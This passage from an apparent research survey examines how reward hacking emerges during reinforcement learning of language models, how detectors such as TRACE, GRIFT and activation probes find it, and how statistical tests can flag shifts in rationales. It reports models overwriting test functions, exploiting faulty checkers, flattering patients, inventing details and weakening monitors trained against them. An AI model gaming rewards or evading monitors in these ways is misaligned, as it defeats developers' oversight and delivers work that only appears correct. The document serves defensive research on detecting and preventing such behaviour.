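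Suppose the donor begins 10% of its rationales with a certain phrase, while the model under study does so in only 0.001% and then exploits the checker half the time. Ordinary sampling would turn up such an exploit once in 200,000 attempts. Sampling with the donor's openings turns up one in every 20 attempts, but each counts as only 0.001/10, or 0.0001, of an exploit. Both methods therefore give a rate of 0.0005%.

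The correction is exact on average, but in practice the estimate misses exploits reached through reasoning that the donor rarely writes. Most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning, whereas the donor's openings were about exploits from the start.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
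| 100 | 110% | 44% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

According to EleutherAI, the early estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell at least a hundredfold while the measured rate rose by half, and the later estimates exceed 100%, which is impossible. A low estimate is therefore not enough to show that a training run is safe.

The trend was more informative. For each kind of exploit, the researchers measured the slope of the estimates over the first two or three checkpoints and used it to predict whether the exploit rate would ever pass 10%. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Here, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen exploit that passed 10% had a steeper slope than a randomly chosen one that didn't.

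| Source of the signal | AUC, first two checkpoints | AUC, first three checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from a copy of the same model | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Reasoning from a different model's copy | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Reasoning written by Claude on request | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Likelihood of sample exploits, no reasoning | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The copy of the model under study probably did best because its openings were closest to what that model would have written. At the first checkpoint, its five-word openings had an average log-probability of −15.8, compared with −28.8 for Claude's and −44.5 for the different model's. Its 100-word openings led to exploits 18.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for Claude's.

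However, these results cover only 16 cases, six of which passed 10%. Eight of the other ten came from control training on data that taught no exploits. The test therefore mostly measured whether a model had trained on exploits, which EleutherAI says was too easy. The harder comparison is within the exploit-trained model, where two kinds of exploit stayed below 10%. The perfect score means that both had flatter slopes than the six that passed 10%. A random ordering would have a 1 in 28 chance of producing this result, so the evidence is encouraging but weak, especially since the researchers compared several methods.

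### Can both results be right?

Beigi and colleagues tested what a model could explain when asked about a hack, while EleutherAI's word search covered what a model wrote unprompted before an exploit. The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because a model can learn to explain a loophole while its own few exploits are still accidental.

EleutherAI also found that the model's readiness to continue exploit-related reasoning rose early enough to predict later exploits, although most exploits at that stage didn't involve such reasoning. In both studies, the earlier signal came from prompting the model toward the exploit, and its unprompted rationales showed less.

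Accidental exploits may matter because they give reinforcement learning something to reward. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) shows that a model can exploit a reward without understanding it. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest, with a bonus for using one word. The prompt didn't mention the bonus. "Copper" appeared in 0.31% of stories at first and in half of them by step 45. "Tuesday", which has little to do with forests, rose from 0.16% to 47.7% in 100 steps.

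A deliberate exploit can then displace the accidents if it earns the reward more reliably. In one of Deng and colleagues' coding environments, the prompt included example tests, and passing them was enough for full reward. Among rollouts that passed only those tests, ordinary incorrect solutions were at first much more common than code that listed the expected outputs, but the listed outputs eventually dominated. The growth model would predict this, because a list of the right outputs always passes the examples, while an incorrect solution passes them only by luck. The models didn't write out any reasoning, so these runs can't show whether a change in rationales came first.

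The early test rewriting that Wu and Tang observed is harder to classify. They call it failed hacking, but the rewritten tests contained real checks, so the models may simply have been writing tests for their own code. If so, the hack developed from a harmless habit during training.

Together, these results suggest a sequence. Ordinary reasoning occasionally produces code that passes a flawed test, and training reinforces it. The model becomes better able to explain why such code passes, its rationales begin to mention the loophole, and deliberate exploits become common. No experiment has yet followed all these stages in one run. EleutherAI's model learned from examples of exploits instead of reward, so imitation might explain why its exploit vocabulary grew. Its problems also contained hints, which made the loopholes easier to write about than they might be in ordinary training.

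The length of any lead is uncertain too. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, even a median onset from five repeated runs was off by 23.5% on average. At step 164, an error of that size is 39 steps, about as long as the lead Beigi and colleagues report for their combined score. The lead could vary less than the onset if both events shift together from run to run, but averaged curves can't show whether they do.

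### Statements of intent in a frontier run

In larger models, some hacks have been easy to find in the written reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a frontier model during training. A simple prompt was enough for the monitor, because the model often stated its plans openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack". A second monitor, given only the model's actions, caught almost no hacks that the first had missed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests models that use software tools, also found that many exploits were explicitly justified in the reasoning.

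OpenAI's monitor flagged rollouts in which the model was already trying to subvert the tests, so its results measure how common hacking was at each point in training. To show that a change came before the hacking, OpenAI would have had to find that some other feature of the reasoning, such as discussion of how the tests worked, became more common before the hacks spread.

Reasoning about grading and oversight can also increase without a surge in hacking. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before any safety training. As training went on, the model wrote more about how its work might be graded, rewarded or monitored. On tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), the share of rationales that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning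 doesn't explain the trend, because discussion of oversight also increased in a test where reasoning length stayed roughly constant. Yet successful reward hacking remained very low across all training environments.

This resembles the ability to predict what an evaluator will accept, which in the PRIME experiment passed its threshold 117 steps before sustained hacking. For o3, a similar change in reasoning would have been a false alarm for reward hacking, at least over the period OpenAI studied. This may be because o3's training environments had few loopholes it could use, whereas Beigi and colleagues left three open on purpose. Reasoning about the evaluator may therefore be a useful warning only when there are loopholes to exploit.

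More recent models may also be less open about their plans than the one OpenAI monitored in 2025. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, during some of OpenAI's recent training, the models that scored rollouts could see the written reasoning, so training might have rewarded reasoning that merely looked acceptable. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the accident, which found no sign of serious damage.

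Even when a model writes about its evaluator, the words it uses can change during training. o3 increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be grading or monitoring it. OpenAI's researchers found these terms only after a lot of manual reading, and a search for words like "cheat" and "bypass" would have missed them.

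## What can be measured when the wording gives nothing away?

A model can exploit its reward while its written reasoning looks ordinary. For example, a maths problem might begin with its own correct answer, formatted like a problem number. The model writes out a derivation, gets a different result, then corrects a supposed mistake to reach the answer given in the prompt. A search for words like "cheat" would find nothing, and a second model reading the text might classify it as careful checking. Wang, Joshi and colleagues call this implicit reward hacking in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025). The PRIME experiment found a milder form of the problem, in which the rationales left out some of what the model could explain when asked.

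Researchers have therefore looked for signs that don't depend on wording. They have measured how early in its reasoning a model could have earned the reward, and what happens inside the network as it processes the text.

### Cutting the reasoning short

TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation) assumes that exploiting a loophole takes less work than solving the problem. A model that already has its answer from a loophole doesn't need most of its rationale, however long the rationale is. To measure how much it needs, Wang and colleagues take four steps:

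1. Cut the rationale off at several points.
2. Add a marker that ends the reasoning, so that the model has to answer at once.
3. Average the proxy reward of the answers at each point. In maths, they sampled five answers per cut. In coding, they sampled one and usually took the share of tests it passed.
4. Plot the average reward against the share of the rationale kept, and calculate the area under the curve.

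The table shows how two rationales might score.

| Share of rationale kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits a loophole | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |
| Solves the problem | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

With five equally spaced points, the area is a quarter of the sum of the three middle rewards and half of each end reward. The rationale that exploits a loophole has an area of 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.95 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.975. The two rationales earn almost the same reward when complete, so they would be hard to tell apart on the reward curve.

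An older version of this test checked whether the model gave the same answer after each cut. TRACE checks the reward instead because many answers can exploit the same loophole. If a faulty checker accepts any negative number, a model might answer −12 after one cut and −40 after another, and earn full reward both times.

### How well does TRACE find hacks?

Wang and colleagues planted four loopholes, then trained models with them, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family.

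| | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | The correct answer appears before the problem, like a problem number | The checker accepts any negative number |
| Coding | The prompt contains the solution, with an instruction not to use it | The checker accepts any program containing "else" |

Hacks that relied on the prompt were identified by replacing the correct hint with a wrong one and checking whether the model then failed. Those that exploited a scoring loophole were identified by rescoring the response with the loophole closed.

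TRACE reportedly improved on the F1 scores of chain-of-thought monitors by over 65% in maths, where the monitor had 72 billion parameters, and by over 30% in coding, where it had 32 billion. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. One test used a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to rely on hints in the prompt, and mixed its hacks with its honest answers to problems without hints. TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1 in maths, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor. In coding, it reached about 0.6, while the monitor stayed below 0.1.

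Some of these hacks would be easy to find in other ways. To exploit the negative-number loophole, a model sometimes worked out a positive answer and then put a minus sign in front of it. The monitor often missed this, but a program comparing the final answer with the last line of the working would have found it.

Text monitors also do better when exploiting the loophole requires some reasoning. When the researchers turned the hint into a short calculation, the model had to write out the steps, and the 72-billion-parameter monitor could recognise the hack. TRACE might do worse here, because the model would need more of its rationale to earn the reward. The two methods could therefore complement each other.

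During training, the average TRACE score rose sharply as a model began to hack and stayed flat in a model trained without the loophole. Rationale length and divergence from the starting policy changed similarly in both models, so neither distinguished the one that was hacking. The experiments don't show the TRACE score rising before the hacking did. But because TRACE scores each response separately, it could still give early warning by picking out hacks while they are a small share of rollouts.

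### Easy problems also give large areas

A large area shows only that the model didn't need much of its rationale. If a model can answer 90% of simple arithmetic questions without any reasoning, its area on those questions will be around 0.9 even though it isn't exploiting anything. Multiple-choice questions also raise the area, because a guess among four options gets the reward a quarter of the time.

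The area can also grow as a model gets better at its task. Suppose the honest model in the table learns to reach its answer halfway through and spends the rest of the rationale checking it. Its rewards might then be 0.05, 0.10, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95, which give an area of 0.625 instead of 0.40. Wang and colleagues call this problem overthinking. They suggest comparing the trained model with the original one on problems known to have no loopholes, but they haven't tested this correction.

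Their detector uses the model's average score before training as its baseline. They reason that at that point the model earns rewards mostly on the easiest problems, so its score reflects how little reasoning those problems need. If the trained model needs even less on harder problems, it is probably taking a shortcut. But the average is a strict threshold, since about half of the original model's responses would exceed it if the scores were spread evenly around it. If the original model already exploits some hints, the baseline is too high and the detector will miss hacks.

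### Can TRACE reveal an unknown loophole?

Wang and colleagues also used TRACE to look for the loophole itself. They trained a model on maths problems, about a quarter of which had the answer disguised as a problem number. An algorithm sorted the responses into two clusters by their TRACE scores alone. A language model then compared examples from each cluster and correctly identified the disguised answers as the loophole. When a chain-of-thought monitor did the sorting, the comparison didn't reveal the loophole.

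However, the language model had a lot of help, because it was told in its instructions that hacking cases "typically have hints at the beginning" of the question. The experiment therefore shows that TRACE scores can separate the affected problems from the others, which is useful to a developer who reads both groups, but not that a model could name a loophole nobody had described to it.

### Reading gradients and activations

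TRACE has to generate new answers for every cut, so five cuts with five samples per cut would mean 25 extra answers per rationale. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a method called GRIFT, which shares an author with TRACE. For each response, GRIFT calculates the gradient, the direction in which the model's weights would have to change to make that response more likely. It uses only a small set of added weights in five layers and compresses the result into a short list of numbers, the "fingerprint".

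An algorithm then divides the fingerprints into two clusters. A reviewer inspects the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the hacks. In the experiments, strong language models served as the reviewer. Each remaining response gets a score based on its distance from the two centres. For example, a response at a squared distance of 0.2 from the hacking centre and 1.0 from the other would score e^−0.2 / (e^−0.2 + e^−1.0) ≈ 0.69, so GRIFT would rate it as more likely to be a hack than not.

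On coding problems with the solution in the prompt, GRIFT reached an F1 of around 0.8, compared with 0.6 for TRACE and 0.1 for a text monitor. It also did best on multiple-choice logic questions, where "hacking" meant choosing the right answer after faulty reasoning. On maths problems, GRIFT was reliable from the earliest checkpoints tested, well before hacking became dominant at step 20. In those early steps, TRACE reached at most 0.53 and the text monitor at most 0.43. Unlike the other two methods, GRIFT had the advantage of some human-style labelling.

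GRIFT's accuracy dropped once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because its clustering algorithm tends to produce groups of similar size. The groups are also very unequal when hacking first appears, in perhaps 1% of responses. The tests used checkpoints where hacking was already present but not yet dominant, so it is unclear how well GRIFT would work at the start, when a warning would be most valuable.

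Another approach is to read a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes each token. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one version of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They trained simple classifiers to tell the two versions' activations apart, then used the classifiers to estimate the probability of hacking at every token. Averaging these estimates over tokens and layers gives a score for the whole response.

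The classifiers were tested on model versions whose training data contained between 5% and 90% hacking examples. F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 across three model families, using GPT-4o's judgment of the answers as the reference. The timing of the signal within a response varied by family. In a Llama model, it was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded, while in a Qwen model it grew towards the end. A monitor that read only the opening of each rationale might therefore work for one model but not another.

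A developer could use activations to stop a response before the model finishes it. But these models learned hacking from examples rather than through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show whether the signal would appear before hacking spreads in a training run. The classifiers also learned to distinguish two fine-tuned models, which may have differed in tone or style as well as in hacking.

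### When ordinary training makes reasoning easier to monitor

Any of these signals could become stronger or weaker as training continues. Penalising bad reasoning can remove it from the text without removing the behaviour. The risk is greatest when the model needs the penalised reasoning to earn its reward. A rule about style, such as writing everything in capital letters, doesn't conflict with the reward in this way because the model can still write down the steps it relies on.

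Training that scores only the answer and its format can make reasoning more informative. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) followed two models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters through 800 steps of this training. In their main test, they inserted hints into questions and had a monitor judge from the reasoning whether the hints had influenced the model. They scored the monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it caught by the share of negative cases it cleared. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 75% scores 0.60, while one that flags everything scores zero.

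The change depended heavily on the training data. The table shows the average gain for the two models.

| Training data | Gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Coding | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are somewhat inflated because they use the best score from the first 300 steps. Still, the differences between types of data are large. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on science problems made its reasoning considerably less informative on coding questions. After general training, 600 steps on instruction-following data raised that model's peak score from 0.54 to 0.64 and the smaller model's from 0.42 to 0.57.

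Models didn't reliably become easier to monitor as they became more capable. Task performance correlated only weakly with monitorability, and in some subjects the correlation was negative. Training on very hard problems hardly increased monitorability, and allowing longer responses during training could reduce the increase even when performance improved.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to falling entropy and to the model attending more to the prompt. They found no sign that the answers had come to depend more on the reasoning. A drop in entropy can therefore accompany reasoning that is more useful to a monitor, but it might also be the start of mode collapse.

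These changes make any chart of how often a monitor flags hacking harder to interpret. Suppose 2% of rollouts are hacks throughout a run, but the monitor goes from catching half of them to catching 80%. The share of rollouts correctly flagged rises from 1% to 1.6%, which looks like an increase in hacking. If hacking instead doubles to 4% while the catch rate falls from 50% to 25%, that share stays at 1%.

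### An alarm and a training target

A developer can calculate a statistic such as the TRACE score during training and investigate if it changes. Used this way, the score isn't directly pushed down by training, because the policy gets no reward for lowering it. If the developer adds a penalty for high scores, training reinforces anything that lowers them, whether that is hacking less or hacking in ways the score misses. Wang and colleagues expect that such a penalty would produce hacks with low scores, though they didn't test this.

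Choosing checkpoints by the statistic lies between these uses. Suppose a developer has 100 checkpoints from many runs. Fifty don't hack, 40 hack in a way that sets off the alarm, and 10 hack in a way that doesn't. Discarding the 40 cuts the share that hack from 50% to 17%, so the selection is worthwhile. But the alarm, which caught 80% of the original hacking checkpoints, catches none of those that remain. If the developer starts new runs from the remaining checkpoints and selects again, the hacks that the alarm misses can become more common each time.

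Selection exerts much weaker pressure than a reward does. A developer who picks the best of 10 checkpoints uses 10 scores. A training run with 256 rollouts per step uses more than 100,000 scores in 400 steps, and each one can adjust the weights.

Filtering training data by a statistic is another intermediate case. The GRIFT researchers stopped training a 3-billion-parameter model before hacking took over, sampled new responses and kept those with correct answers. They then used different methods to select responses for further training. The table gives accuracy on the real task.

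| Training | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| With the loophole, no intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Stopped early, before filtering | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Selection by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Selection by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% |

GRIFT gave better results than the other filters, but much worse results than training without the loophole. Of the maths responses it kept, 88% passed the test with a wrong hint, compared with 71% for TRACE. GRIFT failed to recognise that the other 12% depended on the hint, and the model trained on them. One round of filtering can't show whether such responses would accumulate over many rounds.

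### Training against a monitor

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested what happens when a monitor's verdict affects the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B in three environments. In coding, the model could overwrite the function that tested its code. In medical chat, it could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In biography writing, it could raise its score by inventing details. They repeated each experiment with 10 random seeds. The model answered without a written rationale, so the monitors judged only its output or its activations.

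The monitors were a 235-billion-parameter judge model and a probe, a small classifier that runs on activations. When either one flagged a coding response, the model received a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution. All 10 coding runs without a monitor ended up hacking, as did most runs with either monitor. After training with the judge, the model scored 12.7% on problems without the loophole, only slightly better than before training and far below a model trained without the loophole. After training with the probe, it scored slightly worse than before training.

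A monitor has to weaken only a little before hacking again earns more than honest attempts. A hack earns 3.5 points, and a flag subtracts 3. When hacking broke out, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time and earned 1.55 points on average. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, a hack earns an average of 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 points and an honest attempt 1.55 − 0.3 = 1.25. If the catch rate falls to 75% and the false-flag rate stays the same, both earn 1.25, and below that hacking earns more.

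Monitors weakened during training. In three of the runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Three other judges, not used in training, lost 30% to 34% on the same runs, so a reserve monitor is not fully independent of the one used in training. Simulated monitors that made random errors, which the model couldn't learn to exploit, did as well as the real ones or better, even when they were right only 70% of the time. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as part of the reward.

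Discarding flagged responses instead of penalising them puts less pressure on the monitor, but it can leave in place behaviour that leads to hacking. When Wong and colleagues used the true labels to discard every successful hack, 4 of 10 runs still ended up hacking. Many of the remaining responses contained a correct solution but also overwrote the test function. The correct solution earned the reward, so training reinforced the overwriting along with it.

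Heavier penalties suppressed hacking more effectively. But with the heaviest penalty, scaled to the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated into useless answers that the monitor didn't flag, which is close to mode collapse.

A stronger judge raised performance on the coding problems from 12.7% to 19.4%. In medical chat, combining a more sensitive judge with easier training problems brought hacking down to the level of a model trained without the loophole, without reducing performance. Easier problems also reduced hacking when there was no monitor. Only 60% of coding runs hacked on the easiest set, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Wong and colleagues still conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance.

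One coding run shows why a lack of alarms can be misleading. Researchers penalised the model using a very sensitive probe, which at first flagged about 60% of responses. The model never started hacking, so every flag was a false alarm, and by the end of training there were almost none. But on a fixed collection of known hacks, the share the probe caught had fallen from 89% to 48%. The model's activations had changed without a visible change in its behaviour, and the probe would probably have missed many hacks if they had appeared later. Retesting a monitor on the same known hacks at each checkpoint would reveal this decline.

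## How is a shift detected without constant false alarms?

Any statistic of a model's rationales will change from one training step to the next, partly by chance and partly because training is supposed to change the model. A monitor has to ignore most of these changes but still detect a new pattern while it is rare. It needs a stable baseline, a measure of how much two sets of rationales differ, and a rule for combining evidence over time.

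### Comparing like with like

Training batches are a poor basis for comparison because each step uses different problems. Suppose a phrase appears in 10% of rationales for geometry problems and never in others. The phrase would appear in 2% of rationales in a batch with 20% geometry problems and in 5% in a batch with 50%, even if the model hadn't changed.

A developer can avoid constant false alarms by setting aside a fixed set of problems and having each checkpoint solve them again. With 100 problems and five rationales for each, a check takes 500 rollouts. That is about 12% of the 4,096 rollouts in one of Cui and colleagues' training batches, or 2.4% if the developer checks every fifth step. The problems should come from the same environments as the training problems, because an exploit that depends on a flaw in the tests can appear only where the tests have that flaw.

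The sampling settings also have to stay the same, including the temperature (which controls how random the model's choices are) and the maximum length. The software that runs the model should stay the same too. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents tests of whether companies that sell access to a language model are running the advertised version. The tests could often detect when a company was running the model at lower numerical precision. A developer who made a similar change halfway through training could set off an alarm unrelated to training.

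The developer then needs a reference window, a set of earlier rationales to compare the new ones with. A window fixed near the start of training shows how far the model has moved in total. A moving window, such as the previous 20 steps, shows only recent change, so it avoids false alarms from slow drift but can also miss a slow exploit. CHERRL's format hack took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, or about 1.4 percentage points every 20 steps. With 500 samples in each window, that is half the typical chance error in the difference between windows, so a moving window would probably have missed it. Using both kinds of window avoids this problem.

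### How many rationales does it take?

Suppose a phrase normally appears in 2% of rationales and rises to 5%. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a measured rate, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the normal rate and n is the number of rationales. The table shows how clearly the rise would stand out.

| Rationales checked | Expected count at 2% | Expected count at 5% | Standard error | Size of the rise |
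|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 1.24 points | 2.4 standard errors |
| 500 | 10 | 25 | 0.63 points | 4.8 standard errors |

If nothing had changed, six or more of 128 rationales would contain the phrase in about 4% of checks, and 25 or more of 500 would contain it in only about one in 27,000. The usual bell-curve approximation puts the second probability below one in a million, which is far too low because the phrase is rare. Calculating the probability directly from the counts is safer.

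These figures assume that the developer knows the normal rate exactly. If the 2% comes from a reference window of only 500 rationales, it has sampling error too, and the rise is about 2.6 standard errors instead of 4.8. With 5,000 rationales in the reference window, the rise is about 4.3 standard errors. The developer collects a fixed reference window only once, so it makes sense to make it large.

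### Comparing whole distributions

If the developer knows which phrase to count, tracking its rate is enough. Other tests compare the whole distribution of a feature, or many features at once.

For a numerical feature such as length or average entropy, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F(x) be the share of rationales whose value is at most x. The test statistic is the largest gap between the old and new versions of F:

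D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

If 40% of the old rationales have at most 300 tokens and 55% of the new ones do, D is at least 0.15. With 500 rationales in each group, a D above about 0.086 is significant at the 5% level. The test compares entire distributions, so it can detect a change in spread even when the average stays the same. *You've Changed* (2025) uses it to detect modified language models from psycholinguistic features of their text.

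Kernel tests work with texts that have no natural numerical scale. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two items are. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarity within each group with similarity between the groups:

MMD = average similarity of two old items + average similarity of two new items − 2 × average similarity of an old item and a new one

In the simplest version, two rationales score 1 if they have the same label and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example, the four strategies had shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% before training and 94%, 2%, 2% and 2% after. Two old rationales use the same strategy 30% of the time, two new ones 88.5% of the time, and an old and a new one 38.8% of the time. The MMD is 0.30 + 0.885 − 2 × 0.388 ≈ 0.41. Squaring the change in each share and adding the squares gives the same figure. *AgentProv* (2026) uses this version to audit companies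 that sell access to AI agents, by comparing which tools the agents choose.

To judge whether a distance could be due to chance, a program shuffles the "old" and "new" labels many times and recalculates the distance each time. If 10 of 1,000 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 1%.

To compare whole texts, Gao and colleagues took pairs of responses to the same prompt and counted the positions at which both had the same token. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 responses per prompt, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. A kernel (similarity measure) that recognised only identical texts did much worse, because two long responses are rarely identical. But the responses had at most 50 tokens. In a rationale of several hundred, one extra word near the beginning shifts every later token out of position,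 so a kernel based on strategies or shared phrases would probably work better.

A developer can also train a classifier to tell old rationales from new ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the procedure:

1. Label the old rationales 0 and the new ones 1.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest.
4. Measure its accuracy on the rationales set aside.

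If the two groups have the same distribution, accuracy should be close to 50%, with a standard error of 0.5/√n for n test rationales. With 500 rationales, an accuracy of 55% is 2.2 standard errors above chance.

This approach doesn't require anyone to name the feature in advance, and the developer can read the rationales that are easiest for the classifier to identify. But it is poor at detecting a change that affects only a few rationales. If the only difference is a phrase that rises from 2% to 5% of rationales, the best possible classifier calls a rationale new when it contains the phrase and old when it doesn't. It is right for 5% of the new rationales and 98% of the old ones, an accuracy of 51.5%. With 500 test rationales, that is only 0.7 standard errors above chance. The direct count easily found the same rise with 500 rationales because it measured only that phrase.

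### Many features and many steps

A developer who doesn't know what an exploit will look like might track 100 phrases and other features at each of 400 training steps. That makes 40,000 tests. At the 1% significance level, the developer should expect about 400 false alarms even if nothing changes.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the run below 5%, each test would need a significance level of 0.05/40,000, or about one in 800,000. A phrase with a normal rate of 2% would then have to appear in at least 29 of 500 rationales to trigger an alarm. If its true rate rose to 5%, the alarm would go off at only about 23% of steps. A shuffling test would need at least 800,000 shuffles to produce such a small p-value.

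Repeatedly testing a growing sample also makes false alarms more likely. If a developer tests an average at the 5% level after each of 10 equal batches of data, using all the data collected so far, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. The 5% rate applies to a single test of a sample whose size was set in advance, but monitoring requires repeated tests.

### Testing by betting

A method called testing by betting allows a developer to look at the evidence after every rationale. Imagine a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that a phrase appears in at most 2% of rationales. The gambler expects a rate of 5%. After each rationale, the stake changes by the ratio of the two probabilities:

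- If the phrase appears, multiply the stake by 0.05/0.02 = 2.5.
- If it doesn't appear, multiply the stake by 0.95/0.98 ≈ 0.969.

When the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 0.969 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money. Ville's inequality then implies that the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how long the betting continues. The developer can therefore raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20, without deciding in advance how many rationales to read.

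If the true rate is 5%, the logarithm of the stake rises by an average of

0.05 × ln 2.5 + 0.95 × ln 0.969 ≈ 0.0163

per rationale. Since ln 20 ≈ 3.0, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 184 rationales. At a true rate of 10%, it takes only about 47.

This bet is less useful for a smaller rise. At a true rate of 3%, the stake tends to shrink, even though the phrase is 50% more common than before. The stake tends to grow steadily only if the rate exceeds about 3.3%.

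Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use betting to compare two versions of a language model. Both versions respond to the same prompts, and a scoring program rates each response from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier batches which scores are typical of each version. The stake is then multiplied for each new pair of responses by

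(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε

where ε is a tolerance, which is zero if any change at all should count. If φ gives 0.2 to the old model's score and −0.1 to the new model's, the multiplier with zero tolerance is 1.3. The limits on φ ensure that a single pair can't wipe out the stake. The network makes each bet before it trains on the new scores, which is necessary for the guarantee to hold.

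They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to remove their safety training and saved 10 checkpoints of each. For one of them, Llama 3, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time, using up to 2,000 samples. Larger changes took fewer samples to detect. When both sets of responses came from the same model, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

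Richter and colleagues also repeated an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as data accumulated. At a 5% significance level, it gave false alarms in 2 of 24 runs (8.3%) for two of the three models, compared with at most 1 of 24 (4.2%) for the betting test. With so few runs, this comparison is much weaker evidence against repeated testing than the mathematical argument.

Betting also makes it easier to track many features, because Ville's inequality already covers every step and the developer has to correct only for the number of features. With 100 features, each stake has to reach 2,000 instead of 20. Detecting the phrase that rises to 5% then takes about 467 rationales instead of 184.

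The guarantee depends on the reference rate being right. If the phrase's normal rate is actually 2.5%, the average multiplier is slightly above 1, and a false alarm becomes more likely than the guarantee allows. A developer can allow for this by betting against the highest rate consistent with the reference window, or by sampling from the old checkpoint as well as the new one, as Richter and colleagues do.

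### When the change comes late

The simple bet is seriously flawed as a training monitor because the stake shrinks while there is no shift. If a developer checks 128 rationales per step and the phrase stays at 2% for 100 steps, the stake typically falls below 10⁻⁶⁷. If the rate then rises to 5%, the stake takes about 9,700 rationales, or 76 steps, to reach 20.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, solves this by never carrying a loss forward. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write the classical rule as

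M_n = L_n × max(M_{n−1}, 1)

where L_n is the multiplier for the nth rationale, here 2.5 or 0.969. Whenever M falls below 1, the next bet starts again from 1. A long quiet period therefore doesn't delay the alarm. The name comes from the logarithm of M, which adds up the evidence instead of multiplying it.

A rule that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm by chance, so the developer can no longer limit the probability of ever having one to 5%. The usual measure is the average run length, the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. Shin and colleagues prove that a threshold of 1/α ensures an average run length of at least 1/α.

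A run of 400 steps with 128 rationales per step produces 51,200 rationales. The table shows roughly how long the CUSUM would take to detect the rise from 2% to 5% at different thresholds.

| Goal | Threshold | Delay in rationales | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false alarm per run at most, on average | 51,200 | 670 | 5 |
| One per 10 runs at most | 512,000 | 810 | 6 |
| One per run at most, across 100 features | 5,120,000 | 950 | 7 |

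Making false alarms 10 times rarer delays detection by only about one step, because the evidence grows exponentially after the change. The delay would be much longer for a smaller rise. The thresholds are also conservative, so the real number of false alarms could be much lower.

In the earlier reward hacking example, which used the simple growth model, the exploit started in 0.1% of rollouts and reached 20% at step 110. If the developer checks 128 rollouts per step with the first threshold in the table, the CUSUM would typically raise an alarm around step 80, about 30 steps earlier, when the exploit is in about 5% of rollouts. Combining evidence across steps works better than comparing counts at two moments, but this calculation assumes that the developer already knows what to count.

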